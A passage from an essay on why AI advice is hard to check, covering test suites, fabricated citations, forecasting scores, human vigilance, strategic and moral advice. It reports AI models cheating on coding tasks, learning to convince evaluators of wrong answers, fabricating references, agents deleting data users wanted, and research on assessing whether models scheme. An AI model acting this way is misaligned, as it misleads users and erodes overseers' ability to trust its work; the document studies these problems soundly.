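Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, built 500 examples of the first problem. They took 100 software tasks with detailed requirements and working tests, and made five changes to each that contradicted the requirements. They confirmed that the existing tests still passed after every change, and wrote a new test for each change that the original code passed and the altered code failed. One change made a scoring program accept answers with a similar meaning when the requirements called for an exact match, which changed what its scores measured.

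Because the researchers planted these changes, the experiment doesn't show how often they happen by accident, but it does show that many such changes can pass ordinary test suites. The researchers then gave eight AI models the requirements and the altered code and asked them to find the changes. The best model, using a tool that organised the evidence, scored 0.73 out of 1 for understanding what had changed. Two other AI models did the scoring, so the scores are approximate.

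The same paper tests how well AI models can identify which of an agent's decisions a user needs to check. The test uses 100 records, selected from real programming sessions, in which a user objected to something the agent had decided on its own. In a typical case, an agent tidying up after a session might delete saved data that its user wanted to keep. The models saw only the part of each record before the objection and had to point out the decision that needed checking. The best score was 0.52 out of 1.

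Longer records made the task harder. Three of the models, working from the raw records, found at least one relevant piece of evidence in 67% of the shortest third of sessions but only 42% of the longest third. The average record ran to about 54,000 tokens, or tens of thousands of words, which a busy user won't read in full. The benchmark also includes only decisions that users eventually noticed and complained about, so it omits any that nobody noticed.

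Some errors are harder to spot because training has favoured them. In 2024 Jiaxin Wen and colleagues reported that training a language model on human approval made it no better at answering questions about long texts or writing programs, but better at convincing evaluators, who had only a few minutes, that its answers were right. The models in that study were small by today's standards, but the models that cheated on impossible coding tasks were recent.

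### References that don't exist

Checking whether a reference exists takes a minute or two with a search engine, requires no expertise, and is hard for a forger to defeat. Yet governments have published documents citing references that don't exist.

*The Next National Security Challenge Is Research Integrity* (George, 2026) describes three cases from 2025 and 2026 of faulty citations in official documents. By one count, 26 of the 492 footnotes in a report from ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, were incorrect. South Africa withdrew a draft national AI policy after journalists found that at least 6 of its 67 academic citations were fabricated. The US government's Make Our Children Healthy Again report cited studies that did not exist, and dozens of its footnotes carried a marker that OpenAI's software leaves in text.

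These counts are second-hand, and the ENISA figure may include ordinary mistakes as well as invented references. We also can't tell from these cases how many official documents contain false references, since nobody drew a random sample. But outsiders found the errors with a check that anyone who had worked on the documents could have run. In each case, either nobody in the government ran it or the person who did was careless. So the reply's third premise, that the decision-maker carries out the check, failed.

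George cites a 2023 study in which GPT-3.5 fabricated 55% of its citations and GPT-4 fabricated 18%. In a 2025 study, GPT-4o still made up about one in five, and did worse on specialised topics, where readers are least able to notice. All three models are now old, and better ones will probably invent fewer references. But a real paper may not support the sentence that cites it, and finding that out means reading the paper. The advisor may also have left out a better study that disagreed, and to notice that, the reader needs to know the field or search it herself.

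Errors can also cause harm before anyone checks for them. George mentions that a US appeals court vacated an order that relied on nonexistent cases. Someone who acts on a false threat assessment may have no similar way to undo the decision.

### Forecasts that have come true

The usual way to score probability forecasts is the Brier score. It is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

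When developers test a forecasting system on past questions, its training text or search results may contain news of what happened, which can inflate its score. Filtering search results by date helps, but web pages are often updated without a new date, and an article written afterwards may hint at the outcome without stating it.

The choice of questions also matters. Imagine a set of 100 in which 80 ask whether something routine will continue, such as whether a finance minister will still be in office next week, and the routine outcome happens 98% of the time. The other 20 are hard, and the system knows nothing about them. If it answers 98% on the easy questions and 50% on the hard ones, its expected score is

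$$0.8 \times (0.98 \times 0.02) + 0.2 \times 0.25 \approx 0.066.$$

This score looks excellent beside 0.25, although the system did no better than a coin toss on the questions people wanted answered. A developer who publishes only its best results, or a user who remembers only the striking ones, creates a similar distortion.

Small samples create a third problem. Suppose a forecaster is right on 60% of yes-or-no questions. Over 20 questions, it has a 25% chance of appearing at least 70% accurate. Over 200 questions, the chance is about 1 in 400. But 200 forecasts aren't much better than 20 if most depend on the same election. A government that wants to compare two advisors on rare events, such as wars or banking crises, may never collect enough cases.

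People can avoid leaked answers and selectively chosen questions by having an independent body choose the questions and record the forecasts before the outcomes are known. But they then have to wait for the outcomes before they have a track record.

### Staying alert when the AI is nearly always right

Human checkers also have to keep paying attention, which becomes harder to justify as the AI advisor improves. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* summarises research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who argue that the pay needed to keep people vigilant rises sharply as AI errors become rarer. An organisation may then rationally decide to rely on the AI alone and accept occasional failures. It might even prefer a less reliable system that keeps its staff attentive.

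A related model in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) shows why. The AI makes an error with probability $p$, and a worker who makes an effort catches it with probability $q$. If the worker gets a bonus $B$ whenever the final output is correct, the effort raises her expected pay by $Bpq$. She will check only if this exceeds the cost of her effort, $c$, so the bonus must be at least

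$$B = \frac{c}{pq}.$$

Suppose checking one output takes a reviewer \$5 worth of effort and catches 80% of errors. To make checking worth her effort, the bonus for a correct output must be \$62.50 at an error rate of 10%, \$625 at 1% and \$6,250 at 0.1%. The organisation pays it nearly every time, since the output is nearly always correct. At the lowest error rate, the bonuses for 1,000 outputs come to about \$6 million, and the checking prevents 0.8 errors on average. The paper proves that under any scheme that pays only for accuracy, the cost of getting people to make some effort grows without limit as the AI improves.

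Professional pride and the fear of blame also motivate people, so the real cost may be lower. Organisations can also plant errors and pay workers for catching them. Airports already show screeners fake weapons in X-ray images so that managers know whether they are paying attention. If the organisation in this example planted an error in 1 output out of 20 and paid \$125 for each one caught, the worker would have just enough reason to check, and the expected cost for 1,000 outputs would be \$5,000. But planted errors resemble mistakes that somebody has already thought of, so catching them is weaker evidence that a checker would notice a new kind of mistake or one that an advisor had hidden on purpose.

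People may also lose the skill they need for checking. *The Institutional Window* (2026) gives a simple model, which it credits to Singh and colleagues, of workers who learn only when the AI fails. If $\pi$ is the AI's failure rate, $\varphi$ the rate at which people learn from failures, and $\gamma$ the rate at which unused skill fades, the share of cases that people must work themselves is

$$h = \frac{\gamma}{\varphi\pi + \gamma}.$$

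If people learn ten times as fast as they forget, they must handle half the cases themselves when the AI fails 10% of the time. When it fails 1% of the time, they must handle 91%, which leaves little reason to use the AI.

The size of this effect depends heavily on the assumption that people learn nothing from checking a correct answer. The paper finds that without this assumption, the required share still rises with reliability unless people learn as much from a correct answer as from a failure. But if they learn half as much, the required share in the same example rises only from about 15% to 17%. Researchers would have to measure how much radiologists, for example, learn from confirming correct readings.

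### What better tools can fix

Some of these gaps remain mainly because people haven't used tools that already exist or would be easy to build. A program can look for a case that satisfies all of a theorem's assumptions, which would expose the hospital's contradictory rules. Programmers can check their tests by deliberately altering a program, as Sun and colleagues did, and adding a test whenever no test fails. Governments can check references automatically before publication, as George recommends and scientific publishers already do at scale. A program runs these checks every time, so they don't depend on anyone staying alert.

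Tools are less helpful when the request is incomplete. Sun and colleagues removed 484 conditions from the requirements of 100 tasks and asked the models to find decisions in the code that the remaining requirements didn't cover. The best score was 0.56 out of 1. When a model found such a gap, it usually asked a good question about it, and the strongest models scored about 0.95 for this. One missing rule said how to score unanswered questions in a test, a choice that could reverse the ranking of the systems being compared. A tool can point out this choice, but the user has to know what she wants the ranking for in order to make it, and a better tool can't tell her that if she hasn't thought about it.

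Once the hospital has fixed its rules, Lean can prove that every ward will have two nurses at night. The managers still have to decide whether two are enough, which depends on how ill the patients are, how much risk is acceptable and what else the money could buy.

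## Why strategic, political and research-direction advice cannot be checked in time

Hospital managers can watch what happens on the wards and change the number of nurses next month. Leaders often want advice on choices whose results they can't observe or adjust to so quickly. A government can't try out an alliance for a month before joining, and it may need twenty years to learn whether joining was wise. Questions like this often have a right answer, but nobody can establish it before the decision has to be made, and for some questions nobody ever will.

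### Choices that guide other choices

A choice is strategic partly because it shapes many later ones. Eric Van den Steen, who studies strategy at Harvard, formally defines strategy as "the smallest set of choices to optimally guide other choices". A retailer that decides to sell luxury goods, for example, has also largely settled what its shops will look like, whom it will hire and how much it will stock.

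Gans (2025) explains in *AI as Strategist* that this definition rules out obvious choices, because announcing them gives nobody any guidance. It also rules out choices that people doubt the firm will stick to and choices that little else depends on. Van den Steen's theory implies that strategy is most valuable when decisions are uncertain and irreversible.

Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, uses the theory to ask when an AI system could do the strategist's job. In his model, the strategist studies a decision and announces a recommendation, and the manager in charge either follows it or relies on his own judgement. Suppose the strategist is right with probability $\nu_S$ and the manager with probability $\nu_P$, and the manager follows the recommendation with probability $\rho$. The chance of a correct decision is then

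$$\rho\,\nu_S + (1-\rho)\,\nu_P.$$

In one of Gans's illustrations, a manufacturer is considering entering a new market. The AI is right 70% of the time and the managers 60%, but the managers follow its advice only 40% of the time, so they choose correctly in 64% of cases. Letting the AI impose its choice would add 6 points. For the same firm's supply chain decisions, the AI is right 90% of the time and the managers 80%, and the managers follow its advice 85% of the time. They choose correctly in 88.5% of cases, so letting the AI impose its choice would add only 1.5 points.

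Gans's main result is that formal authority adds less when a strategist is more credible, that is, when people follow its advice more often. He expects an AI to be most credible where data are plentiful, and therefore to need the least authority where its analysis is strongest. Gans's *AI as strategist*, a shorter version for managers, describes a retailer whose AI sets stock levels. Store managers see that its forecasts perform well and adopt them. They have no such record to judge by when the retailer asks whether its brand will suit the culture of a new region.

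Gans assumes that AI is strong on data and weak on judgement, and he admits that this partly extrapolates from stereotypes about machines and people. If a chatbot can argue for entering a market as fluently as it explains stock levels, people may believe it about both.

In the formula, $\rho$ is also the same whether the advice is right or wrong, so the managers are trusting the AI without checking it. Suppose instead that they could partly tell the difference, and followed 50% of the good recommendations on the new market but only about 17% of the bad ones. They would still follow 40% overall. If their own judgement were still right 60% of the time in the other cases, they would choose correctly 71% of the time, slightly more often than if they let the AI decide. Even a modest ability to check strategic advice would therefore be valuable, but five obstacles make it hard to acquire.

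### Why results don't settle the question

Suppose an AI advisor recommends that a country replace its old power stations with nuclear ones instead of gas. The minister must sign the contracts this year, but the stations may take ten years to build, and whether they were the better purchase depends heavily on gas prices in the decades after that. She can check parts of the advice before signing, such as the arithmetic and what other countries paid for similar stations, but nobody can check the future gas prices by then.

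In 2050 her successors will know what the nuclear stations cost, but they will only be able to estimate what the gas stations would have cost, because nobody will have built them. That estimate requires assumptions about what else would have been different, and experts can dispute those as easily as they disputed the original advice.

When there are many similar cases, an experiment can show what would have happened without the advice. Kim's newspaper column *AI can boost your business — or quietly make it worse* describes one in which researchers from Harvard and Berkeley gave a business advisor based on GPT-4 to half of a group of small-business owners in Kenya and compared them with the other half. On average, the advisor produced no statistically significant gain in sales or profits. Businesses that had been doing well improved by more than 15%, while those that had been doing badly got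 about 10% worse.

According to Kim, owners of stronger and weaker businesses asked similar questions and got similar advice, but the more successful owners picked out the suggestions that suited their business. GPT-4 is an old model, and a better advisor might do less harm to the weaker businesses, but the owners who most needed help were the worst at recognising bad advice. A government can't run this kind of experiment on its alliances, because it can't assign half the country to a different alliance.

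Luck also makes advice hard to check, because a good decision can turn out badly and a bad one well. Bot Mutiny's *Trump Quizzed Grok on Maduro Capture Reaction, TIME Reports* (2026) relays an account that TIME got from an unnamed official. In December 2025, President Trump reportedly asked Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, how Venezuelans would react if the United States captured their president, Nicolás Maduro. Grok answered that many would probably celebrate. American forces seized Maduro the next month, people celebrated in the streets, and officials told TIME that Trump came away thinking Grok was ingenious.

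One correct answer is weak evidence that Grok is reliable on such questions. Suppose someone had thought it equally likely that Grok was right about them 80% of the time and that it was right only half the time. The celebrations should have raised the probability of the 80% rate from 50% to about 62%. They are also weak evidence about whether capturing Maduro was wise, which depends on what happens in Venezuela over many years and on how other governments respond.

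More cases would help, but strategic cases are few and unlike one another. Gans quotes the economist Frank Knight, who wrote in 1921 that some business situations are "far too unique" for statistics to guide anyone. A country may decide only once whether to acquire nuclear weapons, and its record on trade agreements is weak evidence of how good its advisors are on that question.

Even in ordinary work, an AI's good record on past questions may not mean that its next answer is reliable. Kim describes a farmer in China who had long consulted an AI about planting schedules and fertiliser, found the advice useful and gradually stopped checking it. Then he sprayed a herbicide that it recommended, and by the next day much of his sesame crop had withered. Errors in strategic advice may take much longer to show.

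Advice can also change the outcome it predicts, so the outcome may not show whether the advice was good. Suppose an advisor warns that a neighbouring country will invade within a year unless the minister moves troops to the border, and she moves them. If no invasion comes, the troops may have deterred one, or the neighbour may never have planned one. If fighting does break out, the warning may have been right, or the troops may have provoked the attack.

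Similarly, in Gans's model of organisations, a strategist creates value partly by getting everyone to work towards the same choice, and she can do this even when she knows less about that choice than the manager in charge. A firm may prosper after following an AI's plan because its departments finally worked towards the same goal. Its success would then be poor evidence that the AI had analysed the market correctly.

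### How long a track record takes

Suppose a head of government sets aside most of these obstacles by assuming that every strategic decision eventually proves right or wrong and that the decisions are independent. Her advisor is in fact right 60% of the time, and she wants to know whether the advisor is better than a coin flip.

She has to choose how often she is willing to be fooled. A common standard allows a 5% chance of mistaking a coin flip for skill (a one-sided 5% test) and asks for an 80% chance of recognising real skill (80% power). The corresponding values from the normal distribution are 1.645 and 0.842, and the number of decisions she needs is roughly

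$$n = \left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{0.5\times 0.5}+0.842\sqrt{0.6\times 0.4}}{0.6-0.5}\right)^2 \approx 153.$$

If she makes four such decisions a year, this takes 38 years. An advisor who is right 70% of the time would need only about 37 decisions, or nine years. Both figures are for showing that the advisor beats a coin flip, which is a low standard. If her own judgement is right 55% of the time, she needs about 600 decisions, or about 150 years, to establish that an advisor who is right 60% of the time is better than she is.

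Real conditions are worse than the calculation assumes. Ten decisions about the same war are, as evidence, closer to one case than to ten. Developers also replace their AI models every few months, so after a year or two she would be collecting evidence about a model that has already been replaced. She could learn more from each case if the advisor stated probabilities, because a 90% forecast that comes true is stronger evidence than a bare "yes", but only if somebody can eventually score the predictions.

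Some researchers have waited long enough to score such predictions. In 2023 Philip Tetlock, a psychologist known for testing political experts, and his colleagues published *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*. They scored forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 about which countries would acquire nuclear weapons and which borders would change over the next 5, 10 and 25 years. To give the forecasters a fair chance, they chose things that change slowly. Specialists did better than generalists on nuclear weapons, but not on borders.

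The study is evidence that long-range political judgement can be better than chance. But nobody could score a 25-year forecast made in 1997 until 2022, and by then most of the officials who wanted to know in 1997 whether to believe the specialists about nuclear weapons would have retired. Even if they had known that the specialists were better on nuclear weapons, they would have been wrong to assume the same about borders. A correct forecast that a country will build a bomb also doesn't settle whether to bargain with it, threaten it or leave it alone.

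### Deciding what to research

Scientists routinely test their ideas, which seems to make research advice easier to check than strategic or political advice, but someone must also judge which ideas are worth testing and what the results mean together. Bowkis and colleagues argue that these judgements are hard-to-supervise tasks, meaning fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically flawed.

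They consider a plan in which AI agents do most of the research on whether the next, more capable generation of AI is safe. The agents' research ends in an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the new model isn't scheming, meaning that it isn't pursuing a hidden goal. People read the assessment and decide whether to deploy the model. The assessment is strategic advice because the decision is uncertain, may be irreversible and affects everything the developer does next. The authors argue that even if the agents aren't trying to sabotage the work, the assessment could still be badly wrong.

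Researchers can't safely test whether a powerful model would cause a disaster if given the chance, so they study substitutes, such as how honestly it answers test questions. Somebody must then judge how well the substitute predicts what the model would do. Somebody must also decide which research directions to fund and whether the work as a whole has left out anything important. A reviewer could check every experiment and find no mistake, but the AI agents doing the research might still have neglected the most important question.

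Results are also hard to weigh together when they depend on the same assumption. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each give some evidence that a model isn't scheming, but that all rely on the same theory of how models behave. As an invented example, suppose a safe model always produces a reassuring result and a scheming one does so half the time. A reader who initially thinks the two are equally likely should, after ten reassuring papers, think the probability of scheming is about 1 in 1,000 if the papers are independent. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared theory is false, in which case the tests would be reassuring whether or not the model was scheming. The probability of scheming is then about 9%, even if every paper reported its result correctly.

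A developer might try to simplify the problem by asking an AI agent to pick out the few papers that matter most, but then people have to trust the agent's judgement about which papers those are.

Human scientists have the same weaknesses. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the aether, which most nineteenth-century physicists believed carried light waves. Physicists gave up the idea only after an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory of special relativity in 1905. They could correct the mistake because later experiments could expose it. In fields such as psychology, where claims are harder to test conclusively, researchers correct errors less reliably. In AI safety, people may first learn that an assessment was overconfident when they deploy a dangerous model.

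AI errors are likely to be harder to spot than human ones, for several reasons. Training on human approval removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss. Agents also make mistakes that people wouldn't think to look for, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals to the model that it is being tested. Copies of the same model tend to share blind spots, so ten agents that agree may provide little more evidence than one. Agents can also produce more research than people have time to read carefully, and may eventually rely on arguments that no human can follow. If agents also design the measures of success, a flaw in a measure will affect every later study that uses it.

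This is an argument rather than a measurement, and some of it applies to people too. Human researchers also write to please reviewers, follow the same fashions and have similar training. The authors acknowledge that many current AI errors are fairly easy to catch. Shared blind spots seem the hardest of their reasons to answer, because they would remain even if each agent were as careful as a good scientist. Scientists at rival laboratories, by contrast, have at least some incentive to find fault with each other's assumptions.

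Kirgis and colleagues provide some early evidence on how well agents handle open-ended research in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026). They took two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS but not yet published, and gave AI agents the central question of each paper, six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The papers' authors then graded the results. The agents did all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on the research questions.

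The experiment used only two papers, and newer models have overtaken its agents, so it can't establish what AI can do. Its method is more informative about checking. The graders could judge the answers because they had worked on the same question, but a laboratory that wants advice on a question nobody has studied has no such graders. The agents were also given a question that experienced researchers had chosen and found worth pursuing. Bowkis and colleagues worry about AI steering research by choosing the questions, which the experiment didn't test.

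### Leaders who consult chatbots

Political leaders already use AI advisors. President Lee Jae Myung of South Korea said before he took office that he relied on ChatGPT more than on his aides for research and data analysis, according to The Business Times' *AI won't replace the president. It might govern our decisions*. In October 2026 he posted an answer from Google's Gemini on X under the heading "I asked Gemini". Opposition politicians had objected to his inviting the heads of the Prosecution Service and a new serious crimes investigation agency to Cabinet meetings. They said it would undermine the independence of people who might have to investigate the government.

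The Korea Times' *Why Gemini is at the center of Korean politics* (2026) reports that Lee posted Gemini's answer that excluding the two officials would contradict the Government Organization Act, which places their agencies under the president's authority. One opposition politician then asked Gemini whether their attendance could damage confidence in the neutrality of investigations, and received a warning that it could. Another told a parliamentary audit that, according to Gemini, regular attendance was inappropriate. Lee's office replied that he had used Gemini to check facts about the law, not to ask how he should govern.

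Anyone can read the Act and see whether it puts the agencies under the president. But Lee's critics were mainly worried about whether the public would still trust investigations of the government, and reading a statute can't settle that. Gemini's answers may have been consistent with each other, since an arrangement can be legal and still damage trust. Each side had asked Gemini the question whose answer would help its case, so checking every answer would have confirmed what both sides said without resolving the dispute.

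The political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo warns in *What Happens When AI Is the President's Advisor?* (2026) that AI may amplify leaders' biases by returning their own assumptions to them as if they were objective analysis. A human aide can do this too, but an aide who always agrees with the president gets a reputation for it, whereas a chatbot's answer can look like a neutral second opinion.

The choice of AI model also affects what a leader hears. In *When Federal Agencies Pick AI Vendors, They Are Buying Different Policy Interpretations*, Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026) gave several models the same policy documents and detailed checklist. One document was the Biden administration's rule on which countries could obtain the most powerful American AI systems. ChatGPT and Claude identified its cybersecurity safeguards, compliance requirements and audits. Grok treated it mainly as a document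 about export controls and missed the safety and oversight provisions.

The pattern held across 91 model policies and another 883 documents. Grok typically put more than 70% of its weight on a single theme, while ChatGPT and Claude were more than twice as likely to identify several goals in a policy. The researchers don't claim to know why, and they note that updates could change the results. A minister who reads only one model's summary won't learn that another would have emphasised something else. Comparing the two would show her the difference, but which emphasis is right for her decision depends partly on what she ought to care about.

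### Hard to check now

Much advice that is hard to check today will be easier to check in six months. Suppose an AI advises a company to cut its prices and predicts that sales will rise by 8% by the summer and that its main rival won't respond. By then, the company will know whether both predictions came true. Developers could collect results like these, for instance by having the AI ask its users six weeks later what had worked, and use them for training.

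This is a good reply when people can divide a decision into stages. Gans's retailer could open three of the sixty foreign stores first, write down what the AI predicts for their first year, and decide in advance which results would make it leave. It would then have evidence before deciding on the other fifty-seven. But the test would delay the expansion by a year, during which a rival may take the best sites, and three carefully chosen stores may do better than the rest.

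Delayed results also help when similar decisions recur. A city that buys buses every year can compare past recommendations with how the buses performed. But by the time those results come in, the city has already bought the buses. What it has learned concerns the advisor, and gives it a reason to trust or distrust the next recommendation. That may be a very good reason, but it still isn't verification of the next recommendation. (Whether success on one kind of question predicts success on a harder kind is a further problem.)

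An advisor could build up a record faster by making many small predictions. If a government made four strategic decisions a year and each came with twenty predictions that resolve within months, the advisor would have 153 scored predictions in about two years instead of 38 years. But predictions about a single economy tend to succeed or fail together, so these would provide less evidence than 153 independent ones. An advisor could also be right about all of them and still give bad advice. For example, it might correctly predict how every neighbouring country will react to a proposed treaty, when a treaty nobody had proposed would have been better.

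Waiting to see the results helps least with single decisions that can't be taken in stages, such as whether to attack a country that seems to be preparing for war. It also helps little with research programmes whose value experts still dispute years later. People can sometimes break such a question into smaller parts that they can judge now. But suppose a laboratory closes one programme in favour of another on an AI's advice, and the new one produces a few modest results over five years. The laboratory's experts may still disagree about whether those results justified the change, and the people who could have shown what the old programme was worth will have moved on to other work.

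## Advice that rests on value judgements

The laboratory's experts disagree about its new programme partly because nobody knows what the old one would have produced. But even people who agree about everything that has happened and will happen can disagree about whether advice was good, because they care about different things. A recommendation depends on facts, predictions and values, and people can dispute any of them.

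Suppose a bomb kills thirty people at a railway station, and the government asks an AI advisor whether the police should be able to hold terrorism suspects for 28 days without charge. The advisor recommends the new power. One minister objects that the police already knew about the bombers and failed to follow them. An inquiry can probably settle that factual dispute. Another minister doubts that longer detention will prevent any attacks. This disagreement is about a prediction and is harder to settle, because nobody will see what would have happened without the power.

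Suppose, generously, that this difficulty goes away, and five years later everyone accepts that the power prevented an attack that would have killed 20 people and that the police held 900 innocent people for an average of ten days each. That is 9,000 days of innocent detention, or 450 for each life saved. A minister who would accept 1,000 days to save a life thinks the advice was right, and one who would accept only 100 thinks it was wrong. More data won't settle their disagreement, because they already agree about what happened. A third minister may reject the calculation altogether, because she thinks the state may never lock up innocent people to protect others.

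Outcomes can still change people's values. A minister may meet a man who lost his job after ten days in a cell and decide that she had taken detention too lightly. But the meeting doesn't show that her new view is correct, and meeting a bereaved family the next day might change it back.

Philosophers disagree about whether questions like this have correct answers. The verifiability reply has a problem either way, because either there is no correct answer to verify, or there is one but nobody has found a test for it that people with different values accept.

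### Recognising a moral expert

Someone who can't check a piece of advice can still try to assess the advisor. In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asks how a novice can decide which of two disagreeing experts to believe. He lists five kinds of evidence: how well each expert argues against the other, how many other experts agree with each, and each one's credentials, interests and track record.

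Interests are often fairly easy to discover. Goldman cites a comparison of published studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of those sponsored by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Arguments are less reliable evidence, because a polished debater can look better informed than she is.

Counting experts can also mislead, because some of them may be copying others. Suppose expert $X$ believes a claim $H$, and the novice then learns that expert $Y$ believes it too. In Goldman's analysis, $Y$'s agreement multiplies the odds that $H$ is true by

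$$\frac{P(Y \text{ believes } H \mid X \text{ believes } H,\ H \text{ is true})}{P(Y \text{ believes } H \mid X \text{ believes } H,\ H \text{ is false})}.$$

A disciple who believes whatever his guru believes will agree with probability 1 whether the guru is right or wrong, so his agreement is no evidence that the guru is right. The same is true if he follows the guru 80% of the time, unless he is more likely to do so when the guru is right.

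Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence of expertise. A claim that only experts can judge today may become one that anybody can judge later. In 2000, ordinary people couldn't have said whether there would be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to see for themselves. Someone who is repeatedly right about such things must know something that others don't. But no later event will show a novice whether 450 days in a cell were worth a life, so a novice can't use track records to find an expert on that question.

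Michael Cholbi has argued that novices can't find moral experts at all. Cholbi (2007), in *Moral Expertise and the Credentials Problem*, reasons roughly as follows:

1. Moral experts don't need moral advice from others.
2. People who aren't moral experts can't identify those who are, because telling good moral advice from bad takes the expertise they lack.

Therefore nobody who needs a moral expert can find one.

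Cholbi argues in *Why Moral Expertise Needs Moral Theory* (2018) that moral experts must know the correct or best moral theory. A minister could ask an AI advisor which theory it relies on, but she would then have to judge that theory.

The best reply to Cholbi is that hardly anyone is a complete moral novice, and that even people with good judgement need help. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen makes this reply through ordinary cases in *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*. In one, a man knows that he tends to misjudge what is racially insensitive. His friend Jed has good judgement on the moral questions that the man can assess, so when Jed says the man's Halloween costume is offensive, the man takes his word for it, although he can't see the problem himself. In another, an academic advisor keeps producing arguments that lead a student to revise his considered views, and the old views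 then seem naive to him. The student has reason to think that the advisor is wiser, even though he had only his own judgement to start with.

Nguyen is still fairly pessimistic. He calls a field a "cognitive island" if it has no test that outsiders can understand and no link to another field that has one. Most people can't judge particle physics, but nuclear engineers rely on it, and anybody can see whether a reactor works. Morality probably has no such link. People must therefore choose moral advisors using the same judgement that may need correcting. A person with decent values can find advisors who improve those values, but a racist will choose other racists, who confirm what he already thinks. Nguyen calls this a runaway echo chamber and points out that it can happen to people who are neither lazy nor dishonest.

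Nguyen reports that in computer models by the philosopher Bert Baumgaertner, listening to everybody instead of choosing whom to listen to helped only if more confident people were also more often right. It is a bad idea to assume this about chatbots.

Moral views may not be so isolated, because many of them rest partly on factual beliefs. A minister who supports detention because she thinks the police rarely arrest the wrong person can learn that she is mistaken. Nguyen allows that isolation is a matter of degree and that there may be no perfect islands. Checking facts should therefore remove some moral errors, but the ministers still disagreed even though they agreed on every figure.

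Nguyen also agrees with the philosopher Sarah McGrath that people with different values can't settle on a common licence for moral experts. This is a particular problem for governments. A minister might have good private reasons to trust an AI advisor's moral judgement, but the opposition would have no reason to accept them.

### Taking an advisor's word on a moral question

Some philosophers think there would be something wrong with a minister simply taking the word of even a reliable moral advisor. Alison Hills gives the example of Eleanor, who enjoys eating meat but has realised that it raises moral issues. Rather than think about them, she asks a trustworthy friend, who tells her that eating meat is wrong, and she believes it. Hills holds that adults who can think about moral questions have strong reasons to do so themselves. In *Moral Testimony* (2013), she surveys what might be wrong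 with trusting others on these questions. Perhaps there is no moral knowledge, or one person can't pass it to another. Perhaps people ought to understand why something is wrong, or relying on others damages their character.

In *In defense of moral testimony*, Paulina Sliwa (2012) argues from two premises that nothing is generally wrong with accepting moral beliefs on somebody's word. The first is that people often do well to take moral advice. For example, a couple wonder whether it would be fair to ask the richer set of parents to pay more towards their wedding. They have an interest in the answer, so they ask a friend whose judgement they trust. Doctors do much the same when they ask a colleague to read a friend's X-ray. The second premise is that taking moral advice of this kind means accepting a moral belief on somebody's word.

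Sliwa explains the disturbing cases differently. If a man sees a drowning child and phones a friend to ask whether he should ruin his suit to save her, Sliwa thinks the problem is that he didn't already know. In other cases, she thinks the problem is that the question is controversial or that the person has an ulterior motive.

I find Sliwa's reply convincing for weddings, but it gives less support to a minister who wants advice on detention, a highly controversial moral question. The couple also know their friend well, whereas the minister may know little about how her AI advisor weighs liberty against safety. She also has to justify the policy to the people the police detain, and telling an innocent man in a cell that "the advisor judged it right" gives him no reasons to examine or dispute. Regular reliance on such advice may also leave people less skilled at moral judgement, a risk that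 Landes, Voinea and Uszkai (2024) discuss in *Rage against the authority machines*.

### Letting the human supply the values

A common proposal is that the AI should supply the facts and options while the human supplies the values. The human would then make the moral decision and would only have to check the parts of the advice that can be checked in principle. This works for a route planner because drivers know roughly how much an hour is worth to them.

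Suppose, then, that the advisor makes accurate predictions about detention and recommends nothing. It offers the minister two options, the 28-day power or no new power. She would accept up to 600 days of detention for innocent people to save one life, and the 28-day power would lead to 450 for each life saved, so she chooses it. The advisor didn't mention a third option, a 14-day limit with a judge's approval needed after the second day.

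| Option | Lives saved | Days of innocent detention |
|---|---|---|
| 28 days without charge | 20 | 9,000 |
| 14 days, with a judge's approval | 15 | 3,000 |
| No new power | 0 | 0 |

If $w$ is the number of days she would accept to save one life, she should choose the option with the highest value of $w \times \text{lives} - \text{days}$. With $w = 600$, the 28-day power scores 3,000 and the 14-day power scores 6,000. She has therefore chosen the worse policy by her own values, although every figure she saw was true and she applied her values correctly.

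The advisor can't list every possible policy, so it has to choose which ones to show, and that choice depends on what it thinks matters. An advisor that treats judges mainly as a source of delay might leave out the 14-day power without intending to mislead. Wording raises a similar problem. If the police also held 15 guilty people, the advisor could truthfully write that the power "would prevent an attack expected to kill 20 people", or that the police "would lock up 60 innocent people for every guilty one". It could also report the total number of days without mentioning that most of the detainees came from one minority.

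The minister may not have settled values to give the advisor, either. Most people don't know how many days of detention they would accept to save a life. They work out what they care about by thinking through examples, and the advisor may be choosing those examples.

As a safeguard, the minister can ask for each option in several wordings, some stressing its benefits and others its drawbacks. If her preference changes with the wording, she learns that it isn't settled, but not which preference is right.

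She can also ask the advisor to state the trade-offs behind each choice. In the table, the 28-day power is best only if a life is worth more than 1,200 days of innocent detention, and no new power is best only if a life is worth less than 200. Between those values, the 14-day power is best. She can check this arithmetic herself, and the advisor doesn't need a view about the right number. But this method doesn't help a minister who rejects such trades altogether, and it can't reveal an option or a harm that is missing from the table.

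To find what is missing, she can instruct several AI advisors to argue from rival positions, such as a civil liberties lawyer's and a police chief's. The "lawyer" would have good reason to propose the judge. But someone has to choose the positions, and advisors that run on the same model may overlook the same things. A real civil liberties group has its own sources of information and a strong motive to find what the government's advisor left out.

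### How moral and political advice changes people's judgements

According to the University of Kent's *People are wary of AI giving moral advice*, which describes a 2025 paper by Simon Myers and Jim Everett, people trust AI less when it makes typically utilitarian decisions, which aim for the best overall result even if someone is harmed. People also expect AI to make more of these decisions than humans would.

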